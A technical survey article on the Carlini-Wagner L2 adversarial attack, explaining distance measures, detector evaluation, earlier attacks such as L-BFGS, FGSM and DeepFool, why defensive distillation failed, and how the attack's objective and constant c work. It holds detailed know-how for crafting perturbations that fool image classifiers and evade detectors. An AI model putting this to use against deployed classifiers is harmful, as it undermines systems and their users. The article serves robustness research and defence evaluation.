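# The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and the detection of minimum-distortion adversarial examples

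## Classifiers, distances and detectors

The Carlini-Wagner L2 attack is an algorithm that searches for the smallest change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. It measures the size of a change by L2, or Euclidean (straight-line), distance. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2016 with two related attacks that use other distance measures. Researchers use the attack to find out how small a change can fool a given network and to test detectors, programs that recognise tampered inputs so that a system can reject them. Most of this work concerns image classifiers.

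### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide has hw numbers, one brightness per pixel. A colour image has 3hw, since each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, scale every value to between 0 and 1. The distances below use this scale, except where a study used the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files.

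Most of the experiments use a few public image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 28×28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, such as trucks, frogs and airplanes, each with 32×32 pixels, or 3,072 values. ImageNet is a much larger task with 1,000 classes, and researchers resize its photographs to suit the network. At 299×299 pixels, the input size of the widely used Inception v3 network, each photograph has 268,203 values. The two smaller datasets are easy to classify without an attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used networks that labelled 99.4% of MNIST digits and 91.5% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

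A classifier is a function from the list of pixel values to a label. The network first computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, written Z(x) for an input x. A final step, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

F(x)_i is usually interpreted as the probability that x belongs to class i, and the predicted label C(x) is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. The softmax gives probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the label is cat. The difference between the top two logits, here 2, is the margin. It determines the ratio between the top two probabilities, here e² to 1, or about 7.4 to 1. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Large margins are easier to tell apart in the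 logits than in the probabilities. With two classes, a margin of 10 gives the top class a probability of 99.995% and a margin of 20 gives it 99.9999998%, and most people would write both as 100%.

An attacker also needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel value. The gradient of a logit with respect to the input gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the logit would rise or fall if that value increased slightly. A single pass back through the network computes all these rates. Training uses the same kind of computation to adjust the network's weights, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture. *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) displayed a variant of this gradient as an image. For a desert scene that a network had labelled a lakeside, it indicated that bluer clouds would raise the logits further.

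The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. At the boundary, the two highest logits tie and the margin is zero. If the margin fell at a constant rate, the shortest distance to the boundary would be the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a margin of 2, and each of its 3,072 values shifts the margin at a rate of 0.1, some upwards and some downwards. The gradient then has length 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5, and the boundary is about 0.36 away. Because the effects of all 3,072 changes add up, each value has to move by only 0.0065 to reach the boundary, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. In a real network the rates change as the picture changes, so the formula gives only a first estimate, and an attack has to recompute the gradient as it goes.

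### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The change is called the perturbation, and the original input is called natural, meaning that it was not made to fool a model. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class t in advance and succeeds only if the model assigns that class to the altered input x′, so that C(x′) = t. Targeted attacks are harder, and Carlini and Wagner concentrate on them. They regard an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input.

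Published distances therefore depend on how the researchers chose the target class. The 2016 paper gives separate figures for a wrong class drawn at random (the average case), the wrong class that was easiest to reach (the best case) and the one that was hardest to reach (the worst case). On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner sampled 100 classes because trying all of them would have taken too long. If a classifier gets only 80% of natural images right, the smallest change needed for the other 20% is zero, which lowers the best-case average over the whole test set.

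### The size of a change

Most attacks take their definition of "close" from the family of Lp norms. For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁ to δₙ,

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

L2 is the case p = 2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the entries. L∞ (L-infinity) is the limit of the formula as p grows, and it equals the largest change to any single entry. L0 is the number of entries that change. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count pixels instead, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel counts once.

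Brightening 100 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 each produces a perturbation with an L0 size of 100, an L∞ size of 0.1, and an L2 size of √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Switching one pixel from black to white also has an L2 size of 1, but its L0 and L∞ sizes are both 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 1/28, or about 0.036, makes a faint change across the whole image and has the same L2 size.

The number of values in the image matters as well, because a total of 1 spreads much thinner over a large photograph than over a digit:

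| Dataset | Pixel values | Largest possible L2 | Change per value when L2 = 1, spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 0.036 (9 brightness steps of 255) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 0.018 (4.6 steps) |
| ImageNet at 299×299 | 268,203 | 518 | 0.0019 (half a step) |

On ImageNet, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 1 can be spread so thinly across the image that saving it as an ordinary image file rounds the perturbation away. L2 distances from different datasets are not comparable without correcting for image size.

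L2 is appealing partly because it is convenient. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) points out that an attacker who measures in L2 can simply move in the direction of the gradient. An attacker who measures in L∞ instead shifts every value by the same amount, using the gradient only to choose whether each value goes up or down.

### What people notice

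Attackers want a small change mainly so that nobody will see it, and L2 distance is only a rough measure of how visible a change is. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged this: "No distance metric is a perfect measure of human perceptual similarity."

L2 distance does not always match how different two images look to people. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives examples of slightly rotated or shifted 32×32 pictures that look almost the same as the originals but are at least 15.83 away from them, out of a possible 55.43. A small L2 change can also make pictures harder to recognise. In the same paper's experiment, participants correctly labelled 93% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Other participants saw pictures with a change of exactly 6 in L2, and their accuracy was 89% when the change was designed to preserve the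 image's structure and 57% when it was designed to damage it. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) argues against L2 on the related ground that two MNIST digits of different classes can be closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. One of its pairs, a 7 and a 9, is only 3.21 apart.

Asking people what a picture shows is a crude test of whether they can see a change, since they can notice tampering long before they misidentify the subject. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, measured when people first notice a change. Participants pressed a key to strengthen the change step by step and stopped when they could just see it. For a photograph of a macaw, the median stopping point was an L2 distance of about 1,049 on the 0–255 scale (about 4.1 on the 0–1 scale) when the change followed a direction computed by an attack,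 and about 4,402 (about 17.3) when every value moved by the same amount.

Sen and colleagues ruled out the possibility that another choice of p would match human perception better. On a photograph of a cat, they changed 288 red values by equal amounts, in one version scattered at random and in another placed around the eyes. At equal strength, the two changes have the same size under every Lp norm, but people noticed the change around the eyes at a median strength of 37 and the scattered one at 62. The norms ignore where a change falls, which strongly affects whether people notice it. The study used three photographs and kept only 42 participants after attention checks, so its exact thresholds should not be generalized far, but differences this large are hard to attribute to chance.

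When the kind of change stays the same, its size still affects whether people notice it. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people photographs of birds and asked which ones had been perturbed. When the change to any pixel value was limited to 8/255, participants spotted over 80% of the perturbed pictures. With a limit of 1/255 they did poorly, even though the instructions had included an example of a change that small.

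### Detectors and false alarms

A detector computes a score for how suspicious an input is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Its true-positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of natural inputs it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so it is hard to judge a detector from one rate alone.

Hendrycks and Gimpel avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random natural one. If three natural inputs score 1, 2 and 5 and two adversarial inputs score 4 and 6, the adversarial input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. A threshold of 3 catches both adversarial inputs but raises one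 false alarm, while a threshold of 5.5 catches only one of them and raises no false alarms. An AUROC of 100% is perfect and 50% is chance; below 50%, the detector tends to rate natural inputs as more suspicious than adversarial ones. *MEAD* (2022), a framework for evaluating detectors, also reports the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of adversarial inputs, which is closer to what an operator would experience in practice.

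None of these measures accounts for how rare attacks are. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are adversarial, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 natural inputs, so only 90 of its 1,089 alarms, about 8%, are real. On a test set with equal numbers of natural and adversarial inputs, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be real, but its AUROC would be the same.

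Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions in 2000, and *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) says researchers still have no clear idea how low the false-positive rate has to be. Cutting that rate to 0.1% in the example would make about 47% of alarms real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through the same arithmetic for defences against deepfakes and sensibly adds that what counts as good enough depends on the consequences of acting on an alarm. A bank can tolerate many unnecessary callbacks before large transfers, but not the same rate of wrongly blocked routine calls.

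### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on whether the attacker was trying to avoid detection. Carlini and Wagner tested each detector against three kinds of attacker in their 2017 study, building on earlier work by Battista Biggio and colleagues.

The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks only the classifier. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector, including its parameters, and tries to fool it and the classifier together with an adaptive attack, which uses a new objective that includes the detector's score. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attacks the substitute, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made on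 one model to work on another.

When the detector is a separate model, the zero-knowledge, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers all have full access to the classifier but differ in what they know about the detector. The zero-knowledge test comes first because it is the easiest to pass, and a detector that fails it will fail against the other attackers too. Testing with limited knowledge is informative only if the zero-knowledge attack failed and the perfect-knowledge attack worked. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for researchers who propose defences, recommends the stricter assumption that the attacker knows how the defence works as the default. It also recommends publishing the full curve of true-positive against false-positive rates for any defence that rejects inputs.

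A smaller change of a given kind is harder for people to notice, but a detector can use the network's logits as well as the pixels. An attack that seeks the smallest possible change stops as soon as the wrong class has the highest logit, so its margin over the next class is near zero. A network typically labels an ordinary photograph by a much larger margin. Making the change smaller therefore may not make it harder to detect.

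## Earlier searches for small perturbations and the defence that stopped them, 2013 to 2016

### Why small changes can be enough

For a linear classifier, a single formula gives the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Take two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and the sign of the score decides the label. The absolute value of the score is the margin. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. Among all perturbations of a given L2 length, the one that points along w (or directly against it) changes the score most, by that length times the length of w. The smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is therefore

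$$\delta^* = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta^*\|_2 = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

For a linear model, the distance to the boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector. This ratio is exact rather than a first estimate because the gradient is the same everywhere.

The weight vector gets longer as the number of pixel values grows, even if each weight stays small. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument with the L∞ norm. If an attacker shifts each of n values by ε in the direction that helps the attack, and the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by εmn. With weights averaging 0.1 and shifts of 0.01, the change is 0.8 for an MNIST digit, 3.1 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 268 for a 299×299 photograph. This comparison assumes that the weights don't shrink as the images grow. Random noise of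 the same size changes the score far less because its effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the direction that hurt accuracy raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen, because designers make training easier by choosing components that behave almost linearly. Researchers had found adversarial examples for neural networks by numerical search before anyone offered this explanation.

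### Two searches from 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013, attacked programs that recognise malicious PDF files. Their classifier has a score g that is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and their attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; g(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x', x) \le d_{\max}$$

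where d is a measure of distance suited to the task. The algorithm takes steps of fixed length against the gradient, moves the sample back whenever it strays further than d_max from the original, and stops when the score no longer improves. It makes no attempt to minimise the distance, and this was deliberate. Biggio and colleagues noted that a sample which only just crosses the boundary would count as a success, but that a defender could stop it by adjusting the decision threshold slightly. They preferred to spend the whole distance budget on getting as far past the boundary as possible.

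They also noticed that following the gradient can lead to places far from any training data, where the score is a poor guide to whether a sample will evade detection. They added a second term to the objective, an estimate of the local density of legitimate samples, to steer the search toward regions where such samples are common. This makes the route longer, and the attacker may have to change the file more to reach the same score.

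Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, set out to find the closest adversarial example to a given image. For a target class t they posed the problem

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value within its legal range. The condition on the label is the awkward one, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

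$$\min_{\delta} \; c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \text{loss}_t(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The loss is a smooth function that is small when the network favours class t. A common choice is the cross-entropy used in training, −log F(x′)_t. For each fixed c, they solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from recent gradients and keeps each variable within set limits. They then ran a line search over c to find the value that gave the closest adversarial example. Here c multiplies the distance, whereas in the later Carlini-Wagner attack it multiplies the other term. The paper describes finding the smallest c, but in this formula a larger c favours a smaller change, so the closest example should come from the largest c that still produces the target label.

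This procedure would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate local minima). A neural network's loss is not convex, so L-BFGS returns a successful perturbation that may not be the smallest.

The perturbations were still small. Szegedy and colleagues reported the root-mean-square change per pixel, which for MNIST can be converted to L2 distance by multiplying by √784 = 28. Fooling two small networks with hidden layers took average changes of 0.058 and 0.065, or L2 distances of about 1.6 and 1.8. For AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per value, and the network labelled all the altered photographs shown in the paper as ostriches.

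Szegedy and colleagues also found that the smallest perturbations transferred poorly between networks. They trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training data. Adversarial examples made for one network fooled it every time, but the other misclassified only 5.9% of them, compared with 2.1% of unaltered test digits. A perturbation that just crosses one network's decision boundary often doesn't reach another's. When they enlarged the same perturbations from about 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%. Random noise of that size produced an error rate of only 2.7%, so the larger perturbations worked because of their direction as well as their size.

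### Faster methods, with the distance fixed in advance

L-BFGS was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues wanted adversarial examples cheap enough to use in training, and their linear view suggested a shortcut. If the loss J were linear near the image, the most damaging change with an L∞ size of ε would be

$$\delta = \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

where y is the correct label. The fast gradient sign method computes one gradient, shifts every pixel value up or down by ε and stops. For a targeted version, the attacker uses the loss for the target class and moves in the opposite direction, since the aim is to make that loss smaller.

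The fast gradient sign method doesn't minimise any distance. The attacker chooses the size of the change to each pixel, ε, beforehand, and the method changes pixels with almost no influence as much as those that matter most. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the perturbation has an L2 size of up to 0.25 × 28 = 7, about four times what the L-BFGS search needed, though on different networks. At that strength, a network Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits with an average confidence of 97.6%, so examples like these are well past the decision boundary.

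Kurakin and colleagues replaced the single large step with several small ones of size α, recomputing the gradient each time. In the targeted form that Carlini and Wagner describe, the attack starts from x′₀ = x and repeats

$$x'_{i} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\Big(x'_{i-1} - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla \text{loss}_t(x'_{i-1})\big)\Big)$$

where the clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of its original. Recomputing the gradient lets the attack follow a curved loss, and it finds better adversarial examples than the single step does. It still looks for the most damage within a fixed limit. An attacker can rerun it with smaller and smaller values of ε until it fails, as Carlini and Wagner did for their comparisons, but this finds a small L∞ distance and leaves the L2 distance to chance.

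### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) returned to searching for the smallest L2 change and based its attack on the linear formula. The attack treats the network as linear around the current image, computes the exact step to the nearest boundary of that linear model, takes the step, and repeats until the label changes.

With more than two classes, the attack has to work out which boundary is nearest. Let k₀ be the original label and f_k the network's output for class k. At the current image x_i, DeepFool computes for every other class

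$$d_k = \frac{|f_k(x_i) - f_{k_0}(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_k(x_i) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x_i)\|_2}$$

which is the margin over that class divided by the length of the margin's gradient. It picks the class l with the smallest d_l and moves by

$$r_i = \frac{|f_l(x_i) - f_{k_0}(x_i)|}{\|\nabla f_l(x_i) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x_i)\|_2^2}\,\big(\nabla f_l(x_i) - \nabla f_{k_0}(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose the outputs are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog. Cat leads dog, the runner-up, by 2, and if the gradient of that margin has length 5, the boundary with dog is about 0.4 away. Cat leads frog by 3, but if the gradient of that margin has length 10, the boundary with frog is only about 0.3 away, so DeepFool moves the image toward frog. The steps tend to land on the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthened the total perturbation by 2% to push the image across.

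They compared its perturbations with those of the two earlier attacks. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbation as a fraction of the image's L2 size, with the time per image in brackets. For fast gradient sign, they used the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of images.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | L-BFGS | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) |
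| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.8 s) | not reported | 0.047 (0.08 s) |

On MNIST, the fast gradient sign perturbation had a norm as large as the image's. DeepFool found slightly smaller perturbations than L-BFGS in a small fraction of the time, usually in fewer than three steps.

DeepFool doesn't guarantee the minimum either, as the paper acknowledges. Each step is the shortest route from the current image to an approximate boundary, but several such steps together may not be the shortest route from the original image to the real boundary. The algorithm stops once the label changes and doesn't then move the result back towards the original. It is also untargeted, and the published version does not constrain pixel values to between 0 and 1.

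Each of these attacks gives an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 2, the true minimum is 2 or less. If it finds none, that may be because none exists or because the search was poor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed how easily a poor search can mislead. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network on fast gradient sign examples and measured its robustness after each pass through the data. Fast gradient sign exaggerated the effect of the training and missed a loss of robustness after the first pass that DeepFool detected.

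### Defensive distillation

A much larger apparent gain in robustness came from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Distillation was originally a way to compress a large network by training a smaller one to imitate its output probabilities. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the procedure to make the second one harder to attack. It relies on a softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature:

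$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give about 84%, 11% and 4% at T = 1, but at T = 100 they give 33.9%, 33.2% and 32.9%. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and record its probabilities. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might get 60% for 7 and 40% for 1.
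3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

Soft labels were meant to stop the network from fitting each training image too tightly, so that its output would change more gradually around the image. Papernot and colleagues also derived that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T makes the gradients of the probabilities smaller. They expected the weights to keep this low sensitivity after T returned to 1, though they said this needed further analysis.

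They tested the defence with their own earlier attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). It uses gradients to rank pixel values by how much changing them would help the target class, pushes the most useful ones to an extreme, and repeats, so it aims for a small L0 distance. They let it change at most 112 values, about 14% of an MNIST digit, and ran it on 100 images from each dataset, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. On MNIST, the attack succeeded for 95.89% of the targets without distillation and 0.45% with distillation at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on natural images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points across the temperatures they tried.

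Papernot and colleagues did not run L-BFGS or fast gradient sign against the distilled networks, and they acknowledged that these attacks might still work. They were still optimistic because they considered the existing attacks "approximately optimal regardless of the targeted model". If that had been true, a failed attack would have been good evidence that no small adversarial perturbation existed.

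### Why the attacks failed

Carlini and Wagner found a simpler reason for the small gradients. Papernot and colleagues' derivation holds the logits fixed, but the logits change during training. The softmax divides every logit by T, so the network learns logits about T times larger to match the same labels. At test time the softmax no longer divides by T, but the logits remain large. Carlini and Wagner measured the mean L1 norm of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) as 5.8 on an undistilled network and 482 on one distilled at T = 100.

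To get probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% at T = 100, a network needs logits of 400, 200 and 100. At T = 1, the second class then has a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the probability to zero. The gradient of a probability with respect to the image is

$$\nabla F_i = F_i\Big(\nabla Z_i - \sum_j F_j \nabla Z_j\Big)$$

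The factor F_i in front is now zero for every losing class. For the winning class, F_i is 1 and the terms in the bracket cancel. An attack that computes gradients through the softmax therefore gets zero in every direction, which gives it no direction to follow. In exact arithmetic, the gradient of the targeted loss −log F_t would still be usable, because it equals −∇F_t/F_t and the tiny factor cancels, but after rounding it becomes zero divided by zero.

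Papernot and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They ran their networks in 32-bit arithmetic, and on the CIFAR-10 network distilled at T = 100, the average gradient was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They took the smaller gradients as a sign of a smoother network. But the network distilled at T = 20 had an accuracy of 81.39% and an average confidence of 81.06%, with each wrong answer counted as zero. Its average confidence in its correct answers was therefore above 99%, as one would expect if its logits had grown.

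According to Carlini and Wagner, the vanishing gradients caused L-BFGS, DeepFool and the softmax-based version of JSMA that Papernot and colleagues had used to fail. An attacker can easily repair L-BFGS by dividing the logits by T before the softmax, which restores the gradients and lets the search succeed.

The original version of JSMA uses the logits and has no trouble with rounding, but it also failed. It gives equal weight to a change in any logit, although raising a very unlikely class's logit from −100 to −90 makes no practical difference to the probabilities. If changing a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not change the pixel. Distillation makes this problem worse by enlarging all the logits. Fast gradient sign initially failed because the gradients were zero, but it still failed after the logits were divided by T,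 and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

Larger logits do not move the decision boundary. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies both the margin and the length of its gradient by 100, so their ratio, which estimates the distance to the boundary, stays the same. Every image keeps its label, so every adversarial example remains at the same distance. Distillation had made the earlier searches fail without removing the adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which work on the logits, succeeded every time on the distilled networks they tested.

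## How the attack finds a small perturbation, 2016

### From a constraint to a penalty

Carlini and Wagner start from the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues: find the closest image x′ to x that the network assigns to the target class t. The constraint on the label gives an optimiser no slope to follow, so they replace it with a function f that is zero or less exactly when the network assigns the target class, and that falls gradually as the image approaches that class. They add f to the squared distance, weighted by the trade-off constant c:

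$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x')$$

After comparing several candidates for f, they chose

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The inner maximum is the largest logit among the classes other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit from it gives how far the target's logit is below it. If the logits are 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for frog, and the target is frog, then f is 3. If the attack changes the logits to 2.5, 2 and 2.4, f falls to 0.1.

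The confidence parameter κ sets how far below zero f can go. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 for their main results, so f is the amount by which the target class's logit falls short of the largest other logit, or zero once the target's logit is the largest. Past that boundary, only the distance term has a nonzero gradient, and minimizing it moves the image back towards the original.

### An example with two pixels

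An image with two pixels is small enough to solve by hand. Take x = (0.6, 0.7) and a linear classifier with two classes, in which the original class leads the target by

$$g(x) = 4x_1 + 3x_2 - 3$$

At x, the lead is 2.4 + 2.1 − 3 = 1.5. The weights (4, 3) have length 5, so the boundary is 1.5/5 = 0.3 away, and the nearest point on it is (0.36, 0.52).

The penalty objective should lead to the same point. The cheapest way to lower g is to move directly against the weights, and moving a distance s in that direction lowers g by 5s. With κ = 0 the objective becomes

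$$s^2 + c \cdot \max(1.5 - 5s,\; 0)$$

Until the image reaches the boundary, moving it further raises the first term at a rate of 2s and lowers the second at a rate of 5c. The two rates are equal at s = 2.5c. The image therefore reaches the boundary only if 2.5c is at least 0.3, so c must be at least 2 × 0.3/5 = 0.12.

With c = 0.1, the image stops at a distance of 0.25, at (0.4, 0.55), where the original class still leads by 0.25. The objective there is 0.0625 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0875, which is lower than the 0.09 it would be at the boundary. The optimiser has found the minimum of the objective, but the attack fails because c is too small.

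Any c above 0.12 gives a distance of exactly 0.3. Once c is large enough to produce the target label, raising it further doesn't change the distance for nonlinear classifiers either. If the image with the lowest objective for some c has f = 0, no other image with the target label can be closer to x, because it would also have f = 0 and so a lower objective. A perfect optimiser would therefore need only one value of c that produced the target label to find the minimum perturbation.

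In practice the attack has to search for c. Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, starts at c = 0.001 and multiplies by 10 until an attempt succeeds. From then on the program tries the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that succeeded. By default it tries nine values. With exact minimisation at every step, the two-pixel example would go like this:

| Attempt | c | Distance moved | Lead of the original class | Result |
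|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 1.49 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1.375 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.3 | 0 | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.213 | 0.3 | 0 | succeeds |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.3 | 0 | succeeds |
| 9 | 0.128 | 0.3 | 0 | succeeds |

A tenth attempt, at 0.114, would fail at a distance of 0.285, and further attempts would close in on 0.12. The table counts a tie as a success. Real optimisers take steps of finite size and cross the boundary repeatedly. The program therefore checks the images from every iteration and keeps the closest one that the network gave the target label.

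Carlini and Wagner give a different condition on c: 1/c must be less than the length of the gradient of f, which means c > 1/5 = 0.2 in the example. This condition is correct when the objective contains the plain distance instead of its square. The plain distance rises at a rate of 1 from the first step, so the image stays at its starting point if c is below 0.2 and reaches the boundary if c is above 0.2. The squared distance is flat at the start, so any positive c moves the image, but it may stop short of the boundary.

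### Why one value of c does not suit every image

In the linear case, the smallest c that works is twice the distance to the boundary divided by the length of the margin's gradient. Both quantities vary between images and between networks. For example, defensive distillation at T = 100 makes the logits and their gradients about 100 times larger without moving the boundary, so the required c should be about 100 times smaller.

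*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) cites evidence that the best value of the weight c varies by orders of magnitude across images and models. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) plotted the values of c that the attack arrived at on MNIST and found that their distribution also varied with the type of training. Networks trained on adversarial examples often needed a higher c. This is expected from the formula, since such training aims to move the boundary further away and make the network less sensitive to small changes.

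Both papers describe the penalty as the attack's weak point, because methods of this kind tend to converge slowly and someone has to choose the weight, c. Carlini and Wagner use the smallest c that succeeds. They tested this by running the attack on MNIST with fixed values of c between 0.01 and 100. The attack rarely succeeded when c was below about 0.1 and always succeeded when it was above 1, but the perturbations got larger as c rose.

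That growth comes from the optimiser. It doesn't appear in the two-pixel example, where every c above the threshold leads to the same point. With a large c, the distance term has almost no effect on the first steps, which follow the direction that lowers f fastest. On a real network, this can move the image into a part of the input space from which the distance term can't bring it back to the nearest adversarial example. With a small c, the optimiser reduces both terms together.

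### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f:

| Loss | Based on | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | probabilities | cross-entropy for the target class |
| 2 | probabilities | how far the target trails its strongest rival, or zero if it leads |
| 3 | probabilities | a smoothed version of loss 2 |
| 4 | probabilities | how far the target falls short of 0.5, or zero above that |
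| 5 | probabilities | a logarithm of the target's probability |
| 6 | logits | how far the target trails its strongest rival, or zero if it leads |
| 7 | logits | a smoothed version of loss 6 |

The printed formula for loss 5 must contain a mistake, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number. Carlini and Wagner chose loss 6 and later added κ to it.

Carlini and Wagner tested each loss with each of three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, using 1,000 MNIST instances. With a random target class and the tanh substitution described below, the mean L2 distance was 3.47 for loss 6 and 4.35 for cross-entropy. Some of the other probability-based losses often failed to find an adversarial example. These distances are useful mainly for ranking the losses. In the paper's main results, the finished attack has a mean distance of 1.76 on MNIST, also with random targets, and the paper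 doesn't explain why this is about half of 3.47.

Carlini and Wagner attribute the ranking to how the gradients change between the original image and the adversarial example. They found that the target's logit changes almost linearly along a straight line from one to the other. The gradient of a logit-based loss therefore stays about the same size, so a value of c that works at the start of the search also works at the end.

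Probabilities behave differently because their gradients contain the target's own probability, the same factor that vanished on distilled networks. That probability is less than one in a million for a class that trails by 14 logits. For a probability-based loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, which is about 500,000 times larger. No single value of c works for the whole route, because a value large enough to move the image at the start is far too large near the boundary.

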